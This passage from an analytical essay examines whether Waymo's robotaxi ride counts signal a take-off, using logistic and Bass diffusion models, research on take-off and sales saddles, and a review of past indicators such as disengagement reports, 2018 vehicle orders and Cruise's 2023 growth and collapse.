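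Supporters of the take-off reading can accept most of this. Brooks's fifty years are the time a technology needs to reshape an economy, and robotaxis could take over much of the taxi business long before then. About 15 years after Uber launched in California, the two big ride-hailing companies were providing some 300 million trips a year there, which is faster than Brooks's rule of thumb even for software. But Uber had the advantage he gives to software, because its drivers already owned cars and it only had to supply an app. Waymo has to pay for every car and find somewhere to park, charge and clean it, so its growth should look more like an airline's than an app's.

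### Kapoor and Narayanan on institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for slow change on different grounds. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough need not bring quick change elsewhere. A "normal" technology can still have major effects, but Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expected them "over a period of decades, not months or years."

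*AI as Normal Technology* uses self-driving cars mainly as an example of slow development. According to Prospect magazine's summary of the argument, engineers took far longer than they had expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Its co-author Arvind Narayanan explains in slides for a World Bank talk that once a system has learned what it can from existing data, it must learn by doing, so it can improve only as fast as people put it to use. His example is that "self-driving took decades."

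Waymo's supporters cite this feedback loop, but Narayanan expects it to run slowly, because a company cannot safely put many cars on the road until a small number have proved safe. His example supports him for the years up to about 2023. It is weaker evidence about later years, because a company that has finished this slow stage can copy its software into every new car.

According to the slides, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. A count of cities served can similarly overstate how much people use robotaxis.

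Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position with more emphasis on AI's power. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as defending the status quo for its own sake. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* also treats people as the slow part, arguing that the industry's biggest adoption problem is that strong safety data has not increased public trust.

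How far this argument applies to robotaxis depends on how much else has to change for people to use them. Narayanan notes that factory owners had to reorganise their work to benefit from electric motors, whereas an Uber passenger only has to open another app. Most of the institutional change falls on regulators, who can remove a limit in one decision, as the CPUC did in August 2026 when it approved Waymo for 18 counties. So institutions may slow adoption less in ride-hailing than in hospitals or law firms. Replacing private driving would be harder, because millions of households would have to give up a car they already own.

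## What early growth rates can forecast

Supporters and sceptics use the same growth rates to argue about how far robotaxis' small share of travel will rise. An early growth rate is a fair guide to the next year but a very poor guide to the level at which growth will stop, because of the mathematics of the S-curve.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

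Here x is the quantity at time t, such as rides per week, K is the ceiling that x approaches, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the time when x reaches half of K. The amount added each month rises until t₀ and then falls.

The percentage growth rate follows in a few steps. Write u for e^(−r(t − t₀)), so that x = K/(1 + u). Since u shrinks at the rate r, the slope of the curve is rKu/(1 + u)². Dividing the slope by x gives ru/(1 + u). But x/K = 1/(1 + u), so u/(1 + u) is the same as 1 − x/K, and

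growth rate of x = r(1 − x/K)

The bracket is the part of the ceiling that x has not yet filled. Suppose that in August 2023, when Waymo gave 10,000 paid rides a week, two forecasters agreed on r but expected different ceilings K, one of 1 million rides a week and the other of 100 million.

| Rides a week | Growth rate if K is 1 million | Growth rate if K is 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99r | 0.9999r |
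| 100,000 | 0.90r | 0.999r |
| 500,000 | 0.50r | 0.995r |

At 10,000 rides a week, the two growth rates differ by about 1 percent. Waymo's doubling time was then 3.9 months, so the two rates would have implied doubling times about one day apart. Nobody could have detected that difference, because Waymo announces round numbers and accounts differ by three months on when it reached the first of them.

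Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the problem affects S-curves in general. They call the bracket the damping term, and early data contain a lot of information about growth but little or none about damping. The logistic curve bends slightly from the start, so three exact values would be enough to calculate its ceiling. Other S-curves bend only later. In one of the paper's examples, the damping term stays at 1 until x reaches half the ceiling, so even unlimited exact data from below that point could not reveal the ceiling. Robotaxi ridership might behave like this if the first riders are enthusiasts who differ from everyone else, because the early counts would then include only the enthusiasts.

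### Ceilings fitted to Waymo's milestones

An analyst can still fit a logistic curve, because three points determine one. Each fit in the table uses Waymo's figures for August 2023 (10,000) and May 2024 (50,000) plus one later milestone.

| Latest milestone | Rides a week at the time | Ceiling of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 150,000 | none, because growth was speeding up |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | about 480,000 |
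| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 520,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | about 580,000 |

The last curve fits the past well, coming within 30,000 rides a week of the four milestones from August 2024 to April 2025, none of which were used to fit it. It also implies that Waymo's growth is nearly over.

There are good reasons to doubt early estimates of Waymo's growth ceiling. Waymo passed the February 2025 estimate thirteen months later, and the estimate has risen with every new milestone. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of a ceiling tend to settle near twice the current level, which is almost exactly where the April 2025 estimate fell. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint as a lower bound. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of forecasting methods, reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier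 data make this worse. Some researchers it cites trust no ceiling estimated before the midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that data from the early and middle stages of population growth leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

The advice to wait for the midpoint is hard to follow, though, because identifying the midpoint requires knowing the ceiling. On the latest fitted curve, Waymo passed its midpoint of about 290,000 rides a week in the middle of 2025, so the estimate of the ceiling should now be fairly reliable. But if the true ceiling is 10 million rides a week, the midpoint is still far off and the estimate is useless.

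Such forecasts have a poor record even where data are plentiful. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections. Sandberg and colleagues note that there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

Their main remedy is to use information from outside the curve. For robotaxis, the obvious candidate is the size of the ride-hailing market, which is about 95 million trips a week in the US. If that were Waymo's ceiling, its growth rate should have fallen by only about 0.5% of its initial value as it went from 10,000 rides a week to 500,000. Instead, the doubling time rose from about four months to about eleven, so the growth rate fell by almost two-thirds. The size of the ride-hailing market cannot explain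 such a large slowdown. Either Waymo's ceiling is far lower, perhaps because few people will pay its fares, or something other than demand is holding it back. The curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers usually forecast new products with a close relative of the logistic curve. Bass (1969) proposed it for first purchases of consumer durables, meaning long-lasting household goods such as televisions, and tested it on eleven of them. In the model, some people buy on their own initiative and others buy because earlier buyers have influenced them. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) the rate at which new ones are buying. Then

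f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

The left side is the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product buys it now. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that chance that does not depend on other buyers. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the chance rises as the product spreads. Typical values are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years. With these values, a potential buyer has about a 3 percent chance of buying within the year at launch, and about a 22 percent chance per year once half of the eventual buyers own the product. New purchases peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or a little over six years for these values. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

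To forecast sales one also needs the ceiling m, the number of people who will ever buy. With S for total sales so far, the model gives

sales in the period = (p + qS/m)(m − S)

so an analyst can estimate p, q and m together by regressing sales on total past sales and on their square. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, does this for the iPhone with 35 quarters of data up to early 2016. It gets a ceiling of about 2.1 billion phones and a sales peak 36 quarters after launch, just after the data end. That may have been a sound forecast. It is also what a biased method would produce.

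Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied that bias in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, after noticing that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of people who had already adopted the product when the data stopped. They re-estimated the model for twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and the estimate of q fell by about 10 percent. They then simulated products that followed the Bass model exactly and found similar drift. In realistic conditions, the method could put the ceiling 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. The estimates drifted because the data contained too little information for the number of unknowns, and adding unknowns to make the model more realistic increased the drift.

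Forecasters can't reliably correct an early estimate of the ceiling by adding 20 percent. Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that these estimates can also move downward, depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is.

Better statistics would help only to a point. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimate of the ceiling, the number of people N who will eventually adopt. The estimate becomes informative only after roughly N^(2/3) people have adopted. Up to a constant factor, that is about 10,000 people for a ceiling of 1 million and about 215,000 for a ceiling of 100 million. When imitation drives adoption, reaching that number takes at least about two-thirds of the time it takes new adoptions to peak. The strength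 of imitation can be estimated much sooner.

The theory was tested on American flu seasons, which follow similar equations. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of the peak's height were still wrong by more than 50 percent. When the final size of the outbreak was supplied, almost 90 percent of the forecasts were within 50 percent, so most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the final size.

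The Bass model applies only loosely to robotaxi rides because it counts first-time buyers, while a ride count combines new riders with existing riders who travel more often. The model also assumes that anyone who wants the product can get it, but Waymo had more than 150,000 people on a waiting list in Los Angeles in 2024. The logistic curve doesn't account for people on a waiting list either.

### Three projections to 2031

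Waymo's weekly rides rose from 100,000 in August 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, an average gain of about 21,000 a month. Growth was nearly linear, with the exact figures announced in between all within 33,000 rides of a straight line connecting the two endpoints. Constant percentage growth fits this period less well, since its curve between the same endpoints runs below all of those figures, by as much as 50,000 rides.

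The table extends the straight line to the end of 2031 and compares it with the two paths in the Human Progress projection. Both paths start from Waymo's target of a million rides a week at the end of 2026.

| Rule | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2031 | 2031 figure compared with today's US ride-hailing trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 21,000 a month | 0.7 million | 0.95 million | 2 million | 2% |
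| Double each year | 1 million | 2 million | 32 million | 34% |
| Grow fivefold each year | 1 million | 5 million | 3.1 billion | 33 times as many |

The straight line adds about 1.46 million to the 500,000 over the little more than 69 months from mid-March 2026 to the end of 2031. Starting the two faster paths from 700,000, the straight line's value at the end of 2026, would lower their 2031 values to about 22 million and 2.2 billion, which hardly narrows the gap between the paths.

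The highest projection is about 1,600 times the lowest. Robotaxis would remain a minor part of the taxi business under the lowest projection, while under the highest, Waymo would provide nearly as many rides as all the car rides Americans take today, about 3.7 billion a week. Each row extends the growth from a period in Waymo's record. Its ride count grew fivefold in the year to April 2025 and doubled in the following eleven months, and a straight line fits the whole period since August 2024.

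The rules can be tested against one year that has already happened. In April 2025 Waymo was giving 250,000 rides a week. A forecaster using only the figures public by then would have predicted the following for March 2026:

| Rule used in April 2025 | Forecast for March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep adding rides at the pace since August 2024 | 450,000 |
| Follow the logistic curve with a ceiling of 520,000 | 460,000 |
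| Double each year | 470,000 |
| Repeat the growth of the previous year | 1.1 million |

Waymo announced 500,000. The first three rules each came within about 10 percent of that figure, while the forecast that assumed another fivefold year was off by more than a factor of two. One year is a small test, but it counts against the fastest forecast.

The three rules that did well agreed closely for a year, so that year's results do not help to choose among them. Extended from April 2025 to the end of 2031, they give 1.7 million, 520,000 and 26 million rides a week, a 50-fold range. A model can therefore be right about next year's rides several times in a row and still be badly wrong about the next decade.

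### How city openings add up to a straight line

Steady additions look like a process without an S-curve, but S-curves alone can produce them. Suppose that a robotaxi company opens one city every three months, and that rides in each city follow the same logistic curve up to 60,000 a week. Three months from now, each city will be where the next-oldest one is today, and a new city will have taken the place of the youngest. The total will therefore have grown by exactly one city's worth of rides, the new level of the oldest city:

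total in three months = total today + rides in the oldest city in three months

In this illustration, each city starts with about 2,000 rides a week and is half full after nine months. Once the oldest city is full, total weekly rides rise by 60,000 every three months, or 20,000 a month, for as long as new cities keep opening.

| Months since first opening | Cities open | Total rides a week | Added in the previous six months |
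|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | – |
| 6 | 3 | 23,000 | 21,000 |
| 12 | 5 | 98,000 | 75,000 |
| 18 | 7 | 210,000 | 112,000 |
| 24 | 9 | 329,000 | 119,000 |
| 30 | 11 | 449,000 | 120,000 |
| 36 | 13 | 569,000 | 120,000 |

Riders behave the same way in all three years, and each new city fills up as quickly as the last. But the total grows almost fiftyfold in the first year, which looks like a take-off. It more than triples in the second year and grows by 73 percent in the third, which looks like a product losing its appeal.

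The slope of the line is a typical city's maximum weekly rides divided by the time between openings, so the total depends at least as much on the company's decisions as on riders. If the company opened cities twice as often, the slope would double. If the number of cities grew by a fixed percentage each year, total rides would eventually grow at the same rate. If the openings stopped after three years, the total would level off at 780,000 rides a week within about eighteen months, and a logistic curve fitted before then could not have been used to predict the date.

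In September 2026, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week across California, including the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. This was probably more than half of its total. If later cities are smaller, growth in weekly rides will slow unless the company opens new ones faster.

Adding cars at a constant rate would also make rides grow in a straight line. At 24 rides per car per day, 21,000 extra weekly rides need about 125 extra cars. Waymo's fleet grew from 2,000 in August 2025 to about 4,000 in early November 2026, or about 130 cars a month. These figures are close enough that ride growth may reflect how many cars Waymo could put on the road. If so, adding cars faster would speed up ride growth at once, provided enough riders were waiting. If growth is instead logistic, more cars would bring few extra rides.

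### What counts as a take-off

Percentage growth is unreliable at low levels, which makes it hard to tell when a product has taken off. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) addresses this with a threshold that depends on base sales. In its data on yearly sales of new household durables, a product with small sales could grow by a large percentage without taking off, while one with large sales sometimes took off with a fairly small percentage increase. The threshold is therefore a curve that gives the growth rate required at each level of base sales, and the take-off is the first year in which a product's growth crosses it. The same curve applies to every product, and it correctly identified the take-off in more than 90 percent of the categories studied.

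Their other findings give a rough profile of a product that takes off:

- Sales jump by more than 400 percent on average in the take-off, instead of rising smoothly as the Bass model implies.
- In the 16 categories introduced after the Second World War, take-off came six years after launch on average. Older products had taken 18 years.
- By then 1.7 percent of households had bought the product, and its price had fallen to 63 percent of the launch price.

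*Take-off Disruption*, a set of lecture notes, describes a study of 31 categories in three groups, including eleven durables that were common in earlier research. The researchers built a model to predict take-off from price, market penetration and other variables. Its predictions a year ahead were off by an average of 1.2 years. The researchers warn that some causes may run both ways, since lower prices raise sales and higher sales lower prices.

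Waymo's weekly rides grew about fivefold in the year to April 2025, about the same as the 400 percent rise in a typical take-off, but from a much smaller base. Its 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 were about 0.05 percent of American ride-hailing trips. To reach 1.7 percent, Waymo would need about 1.6 million rides a week. It would get there in the summer of 2030 on the straight-line projection, or in the autumn of 2027 if rides doubled every year.

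If California's ride-hailing total has stayed level, Waymo's share of it rose from about 1.3 percent in September 2024 to 3.7 percent a year later, passing 1.7 percent during its period of fast growth. By this measure, robotaxis have probably taken off in Californian ride-hailing but not yet in American ride-hailing as a whole. The comparison is rough because Golder and Tellis (1997) counted households that had bought a product, not shares of trips. Their price finding also fits poorly, because Waymo has grown even though it still charged 30 to 40 percent more than Uber and Lyft in 2025. Cheaper rides might therefore bring a second surge.

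Studies like this one include only products that took off, so they show what successful products usually looked like in their early years, but not how likely a young product is to succeed.

### Slumps after take-off

Even a true take-off does not guarantee steady growth. Golder and Tellis (2004), in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, followed 30 product categories through their growth stage. Sales typically grew 45 percent a year for eight years, about a twentyfold increase, then fell 15 percent and stayed below the earlier peak for five years. The slowdown came when about 34 percent of the population had the product, roughly half of those who would ever buy it. Products with the largest jumps at take-off tended to have the largest falls later.

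At the 45 percent growth rate, a million rides a week at the end of 2026 would become about 6.4 million at the end of 2031, or 7 percent of today's American ride-hailing trips. This is three times the straight-line projection and a fifth of the yearly-doubling one. Five more years of doubling would therefore be exceptionally fast by the standard of household durables.

Researchers call such a slump a saddle, after the dip in the sales curve between two high points. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis counted a slump as a saddle only if sales fell for at least two years in a row and to at least 10 percent below the earlier peak. They looked at 10 products in 19 countries and found saddles in 148 combinations of product and country. The average saddle began nine years after take-off, when 30 percent of the market had the product. It lasted eight years, and sales fell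 29 percent at the lowest point.

One explanation for a saddle, a drop in sales between early growth and a later recovery, is a gap between two groups of buyers. Enthusiasts buy early, and ordinary customers pay little attention to what enthusiasts think. If the two groups hardly communicate, the first wave of buying ends before the second begins. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) found saddles in between a third and a half of the consumer-electronics cases it studied and attributed them to this gap. In its simulations, more than half of new products had a saddle when communication between the groups was weak, and fewer than 5 percent did when it was nearly as strong as communication within each group. *Blazing Saddles* (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006) tested seven product categories. Only mobile phones had no clear saddle, and the gap explained the drop in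 four of the other six.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis compared this explanation with two others, recessions and customers waiting for the next version of a technology. The gap between groups mattered for information and entertainment products, recessions mattered for kitchen and laundry appliances, and waiting mattered for both kinds of product.

Waymo's rides kept rising from one year to the next, so its slower growth in 2026 is not a saddle. Waymo is also far below 30 percent of any market, but a gap between enthusiasts and everyone else could appear much earlier than that. In research that Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite, ordinary buyers begin to outnumber early ones at anywhere from 3 to 33 percent of the market, and Waymo has already passed 3 percent in California.

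Slumps should also be milder for rides than for appliances, because a household that has bought a dishwasher drops out of the market for years, while a satisfied passenger may ride again the next day. A saddle in rides would occur only if existing passengers left or rode less.

The saddle matters for anyone using ride counts to test for take-off, because products that most homes eventually had commonly went through a few years of falling sales. On this evidence, it would often be wrong to conclude from a 25% drop in Waymo's rides in the 2030s that the boom had ended.

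### Reading the next ride count

Several practical rules follow for anyone who reads or reports these figures.

- **Give the number added as well as the percentage.** Between May 2024 and April 2025 Waymo added 200,000 weekly rides and grew by 400 percent. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it added 250,000 and grew by 100 percent. Somebody who saw only the percentages would think growth had collapsed, and somebody who saw only the additions would think it had sped up.
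- **Plot the count on a linear scale and on a logarithmic one.** On a linear scale, equal heights mean equal additions, so a constant number of new rides a month gives a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights mean equal multiples, and constant percentage growth gives a straight line. Since August 2024 Waymo's count has been nearly straight on the first scale and has bent towards the horizontal on the second. The linear chart makes the early years look flat and the logarithmic one makes the recent additions look small.
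- **Separate old cities from new ones.** Retailers do this when they report sales from shops that have been open for at least a year. If rides are still rising quickly in cities that opened two or three years ago, the ceiling in each city is higher than the early figures suggested. Older cities can also improve forecasts for younger ones. Baek and colleagues did this for Covid-19, when they used American regions already past their peak to estimate the final size of outbreaks elsewhere, and their early forecasts were much more accurate as a result. For Waymo, outsiders can make only a crude version of the comparison, between California and everywhere else.
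- **Give every forecast a date, and treat a ceiling estimated from early data as a minimum.** For the next twelve months, several simple rules will probably do about equally well. For 2031, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the ride count, such as how many cars the company can buy, how many cities will admit it, and what riders will pay.

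## How earlier indicators of autonomous driving fared

Paid rides are the latest figure people have used to judge how close self-driving cars are to everyday use. In the 2010s, they watched how many miles companies drove in tests and how often a human had to take over. In 2018, they looked at vehicle orders, and in 2023, at the weekly rides of Cruise, which for a few months was growing faster than Waymo. Enough time has passed to compare each of these earlier figures with what happened.

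### Test miles

Waymo (2018) announced in February that its cars had driven five million miles on public roads, and called the graph of its progress an "exponential curve". The first million miles had taken six years and the fifth less than three months. Total test mileage by all companies in California quadrupled in one reporting year to about 2.05 million, according to the California DMV (2019). VentureBeat reported that Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), drove 9,776 test miles in the state in 2016 and 831,040 in 2019.

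Many people at Waymo expected to have a large service soon. According to the Australian Financial Review (2021), one person who joined in 2017 heard that the fleet would reach nine cities within 18 months. The newspaper also reported that staff often talked of having solved "99 per cent of the problem". Waymo reached nine cities about seven years after that deadline.

Autonomous miles kept growing for a while. Pressman (2020), in *Waymo Reaches 20 Million Miles of Autonomous Driving*, reported that Waymo had driven half of its 20 million miles in about the past year. The article also reported that Waymo's ride service in Phoenix had about 1,500 monthly users. A Waymo paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), reports that the service gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in early 2020. Only 5 to 10 percent of those had no human behind the wheel, so Waymo was giving 50 to 200 driverless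 rides a week.

Eighteen months later, Waymo's total had fallen to hundreds of rides a week, Tech Brew (2021) reported, and none of the two dozen or so people its reporter met in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler had taken one. The pandemic probably explains some of the drop. Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, in a small area of the suburbs, according to Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster*. If most of the 2021 rides were driverless, the number of driverless rides had risen even as the total fell.

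Stewart's *Autonomous vehicle timeline* shows that growth in Waymo's autonomous mileage slowed sharply after 2019. Stewart estimates that yearly miles roughly tripled each year between 2014 and 2019, from 100,000 to about 8 million, though those endpoints give growth of about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, Waymo would have driven 640 million miles in 2024. Stewart's estimate for 2024 is 27 million, so growth after 2019 averaged about 28 percent a year.

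Test miles were a misleading indicator because a company could add more by hiring safety drivers. They measured spending and effort, and they helped improve the software, but the safety driver handled whatever the software could not. A rising total was therefore little guide to when the driver could be removed. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo had driven more than 20 million self-driving miles by September 2020, of which 74,000, or about one in 270, were driverless.

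Driverless miles were the better indicator. Waymo's total passed one million in January 2023, up thirteenfold in 28 months, or roughly tripling every year. At that pace, it would have reached about 16 million by July 2025, but it reached 100 million. The earlier trend correctly indicated growth but greatly understated its speed. In *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, Waymo wrote that the number "is not a meaningful measure of progress, without context" and pointed readers to its crash record instead.

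### Disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a test car's self-driving system switches off or the safety driver takes over. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
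| 2018 | 11,017 | about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |

Waymo treated miles per disengagement as a sign of progress while it was well ahead. Waymo (2019) reported that the company's figure had nearly doubled in 2018 and explained that a lower disengagement rate "shows that our cars are getting better". A year later, the figure had improved by only 20 percent and Cruise had almost caught up. Waymo then wrote on Twitter that the measure did not give "relevant insights" into its system (Claims Journal, 2020). Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, also dismissed the measure, although his company had just gained the most. He called the idea that disengagements show readiness for commercial service "a myth".

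The objections were sound, even though Waymo's change of mind was convenient for the company. Companies differed in what they counted as a disengagement and in where they tested. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also drove in quieter places such as Mountain View. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving team, warned that publishing scores could make safety drivers reluctant to turn the system on in difficult places.

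Cruise's disengagement rate improved sharply during 2019, but better driving may not have been the only reason. The company reported 43 disengagements in the first half of the year, or one every 7,635 miles. Its full-year average implies about 25 in the second half, or one every 20,000 miles. Cruise attributed the improvement to upgrades and new testing procedures, but outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed.

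The disengagement counts were also small. The Robot Report gives Waymo just under 629,000 test miles in the 2020 reporting year and Cruise more than 770,000. At the scores in the table, Waymo had 21 disengagements and Cruise had 27. Chance could easily move either count by a fifth, so the 5 percent gap between the companies' scores was not meaningful.

Very large gaps in miles per disengagement were somewhat informative. In 2019, Zoox drove about 1,700 miles per disengagement and Apple about 118, both far below Waymo and Cruise, which went on to open the first large driverless services in San Francisco. But Waymo and Cruise had nearly equal scores for two years in a row, and by the end of 2023 Cruise had no cars on the road.

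The California DMV never recommended comparing companies by their disengagement reports. Its spokesman said in 2020 that the reports could not support broad conclusions about technology. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the department repeated that it had not designed them for comparing companies. Commercial fleets did not have to report disengagements. The 9 million test miles in that year's reports are a little over a quarter of the miles Waymo drove in California from July through September 2026.

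The state has now dropped the measure because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies had lobbied for the change, arguing that the old rule made them report routine and harmless interventions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April that require companies to report system failures, hard braking, miles driven, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs someone to move it. These measures are closer to what other road users notice.

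### The 2018 vehicle orders

In March 2018 Waymo agreed with Jaguar Land Rover to add up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars to its fleet. According to Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), that many cars would be enough for about a million trips on a typical day. Two months later Waymo announced an order for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Many people took the two deals, for up to 82,000 vehicles in total, as signs that a national service was only a few years away.

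Eight years later, Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles, 5 percent of that number. It last reported more than 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7 percent of the million rides a day.

To provide a million trips a day, each of the 20,000 Jaguars ordered would have had to give 50 rides a day, about twice the 24 that Waymo's cars gave in the spring of 2026. At 24 rides a day, the whole order would have provided 480,000 trips.

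The announcements were also looser than they sounded. An order for "up to" a certain number of vehicles sets a maximum but commits the buyer to very little. Waymo expected the Jaguars "in the next few years", while Jaguar Land Rover (2018) spoke of the first two years of production. *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (Korosec, 2018) noted that Waymo had given no date for completing the minivan order. The most useful figure in that article was the much smaller number of minivans Chrysler had delivered by then, which was 600.

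Software, rather than vehicle supply, limited Waymo in those years. It could not use tens of thousands of cars until its software could drive them without a human, and the orders gave no indication of whether it could. They did show which car Waymo would use, since Jaguars still made up most of its fleet in the summer of 2026. When a robotaxi company announces a large order, the number of vehicles delivered is the more useful figure.

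### Cruise in 2023

Cruise comes closest to a direct test of ride counts as an indicator, because it published the same kind of figure that Waymo publishes now, and the two companies' figures were similar in the summer of 2023. In the autumn of 2022 Cruise gave 2,783 paid driverless rides in three months, four times as many as in the previous quarter, according to The Verge Today. That is about 210 a week. By July 2023 it was giving more than 10,000 a week. Waymo announced 10,000 paid rides a week in August.

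Vogt presented the figures to investors on GM's earnings call of 25 July, transcribed in MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023). Rides had grown by an average of 49 percent a month for six months, and operating cost per mile was falling by 15 percent a month. Cruise had 390 driverless cars on the road at once, and Vogt promised "several times this scale within the next six months". He called the growth exponential and said that Cruise was "no longer a science project". Waymo made a similar claim in 2026, when it wrote that it was no longer proving a concept.

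Cruise's rides were growing 49 percent a month, doubling every seven or eight weeks. Over the following nine months, Waymo's rides took almost four months to double. If Cruise had kept up its pace for another year, it would have reached about 1.2 million rides a week in July 2024, more than Waymo aimed to reach by the end of 2026. A comparison of the two companies' ride counts would have favored Cruise.

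On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand in San Francisco. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the passenger, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet in the city to 150 cars, according to Michigan Public's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023).

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed officials video at a meeting the next day that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage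 on 13 October. Cruise said it had given regulators the entire video from the start.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them, Smart Cities Dive (2023) reported. Vogt had left by mid-November, and the company laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

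GM kept Cruise for another year, then stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to scale the business and an increasingly competitive market, but did not mention the crash. It expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year. By then it had put more than $10 billion into Cruise (Shepardson and Eckert, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*).

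### Whether any other figure gave a warning

The ride count did not reflect the harm, which fell on people outside the cars. It recorded only how passengers responded, and they liked the service. Vogt reported 85,000 five-star reviews in San Francisco alone.

Crash rates were the obvious alternative, but the published ones were misleading. Vogt told investors that Cruise's cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million miles, and a company blog post put the reduction at 65 percent. The comparison depended on an estimate that human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco crash once every 15,414 miles. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found two reasons to think this estimate overstated how often human drivers crash. The estimate combined two datasets and may have counted some crashes twice.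 It also used a higher crash rate for the whole city than the one its researchers were confident of for a small part of it.

Chen and Shladover used reports that companies had filed with the state to compare the crash rates of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars between March 2022 and August 2023 with those of Uber's human drivers in 2020, all within San Francisco and away from freeways. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. This is the only published figure that correctly distinguished the two companies.

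Cruise's collision rate would still have been a weak reason to bet against the company. Chen and Shladover warned that they had too little data to conclude that either system was safer or more dangerous than a human driver. Robotaxi companies must also report trivial contacts that human drivers often don't report, so a higher rate for Cruise does not prove that it drove worse than people. The difference between Cruise and Waymo is more informative because both companies reported under the same rules, but the paper appeared in January 2024, three months after the crash. Cruise's early filings contained little data, with one collision reported in about 26,800 miles in the autumn of 2022.

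Some warning signs about Cruise were public before the crash. At hearings in August 2023, San Francisco's police and fire departments described nearly 75 incidents in which self-driving cars had interfered with rescue work, for example by running over fire hoses or driving through emergency tape. That total included Waymo's cars as well as Cruise's, so it did not show which company had the bigger problem. The order to halve the fleet applied only to Cruise and came six weeks before the crash. A careful reader could have concluded in August that Cruise might lose its permit after another serious incident, but not that one would happen or that Cruise would handle it so badly.

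The frequency of remote assistance would have been an even more useful indicator, but the New York Times reported how often Cruise's staff had to step in only after the crash. Outsiders can now count how often Waymo's cars in California stop for help, so they know more about Waymo's use of remote assistance in 2026 than they did about Cruise's in 2023.

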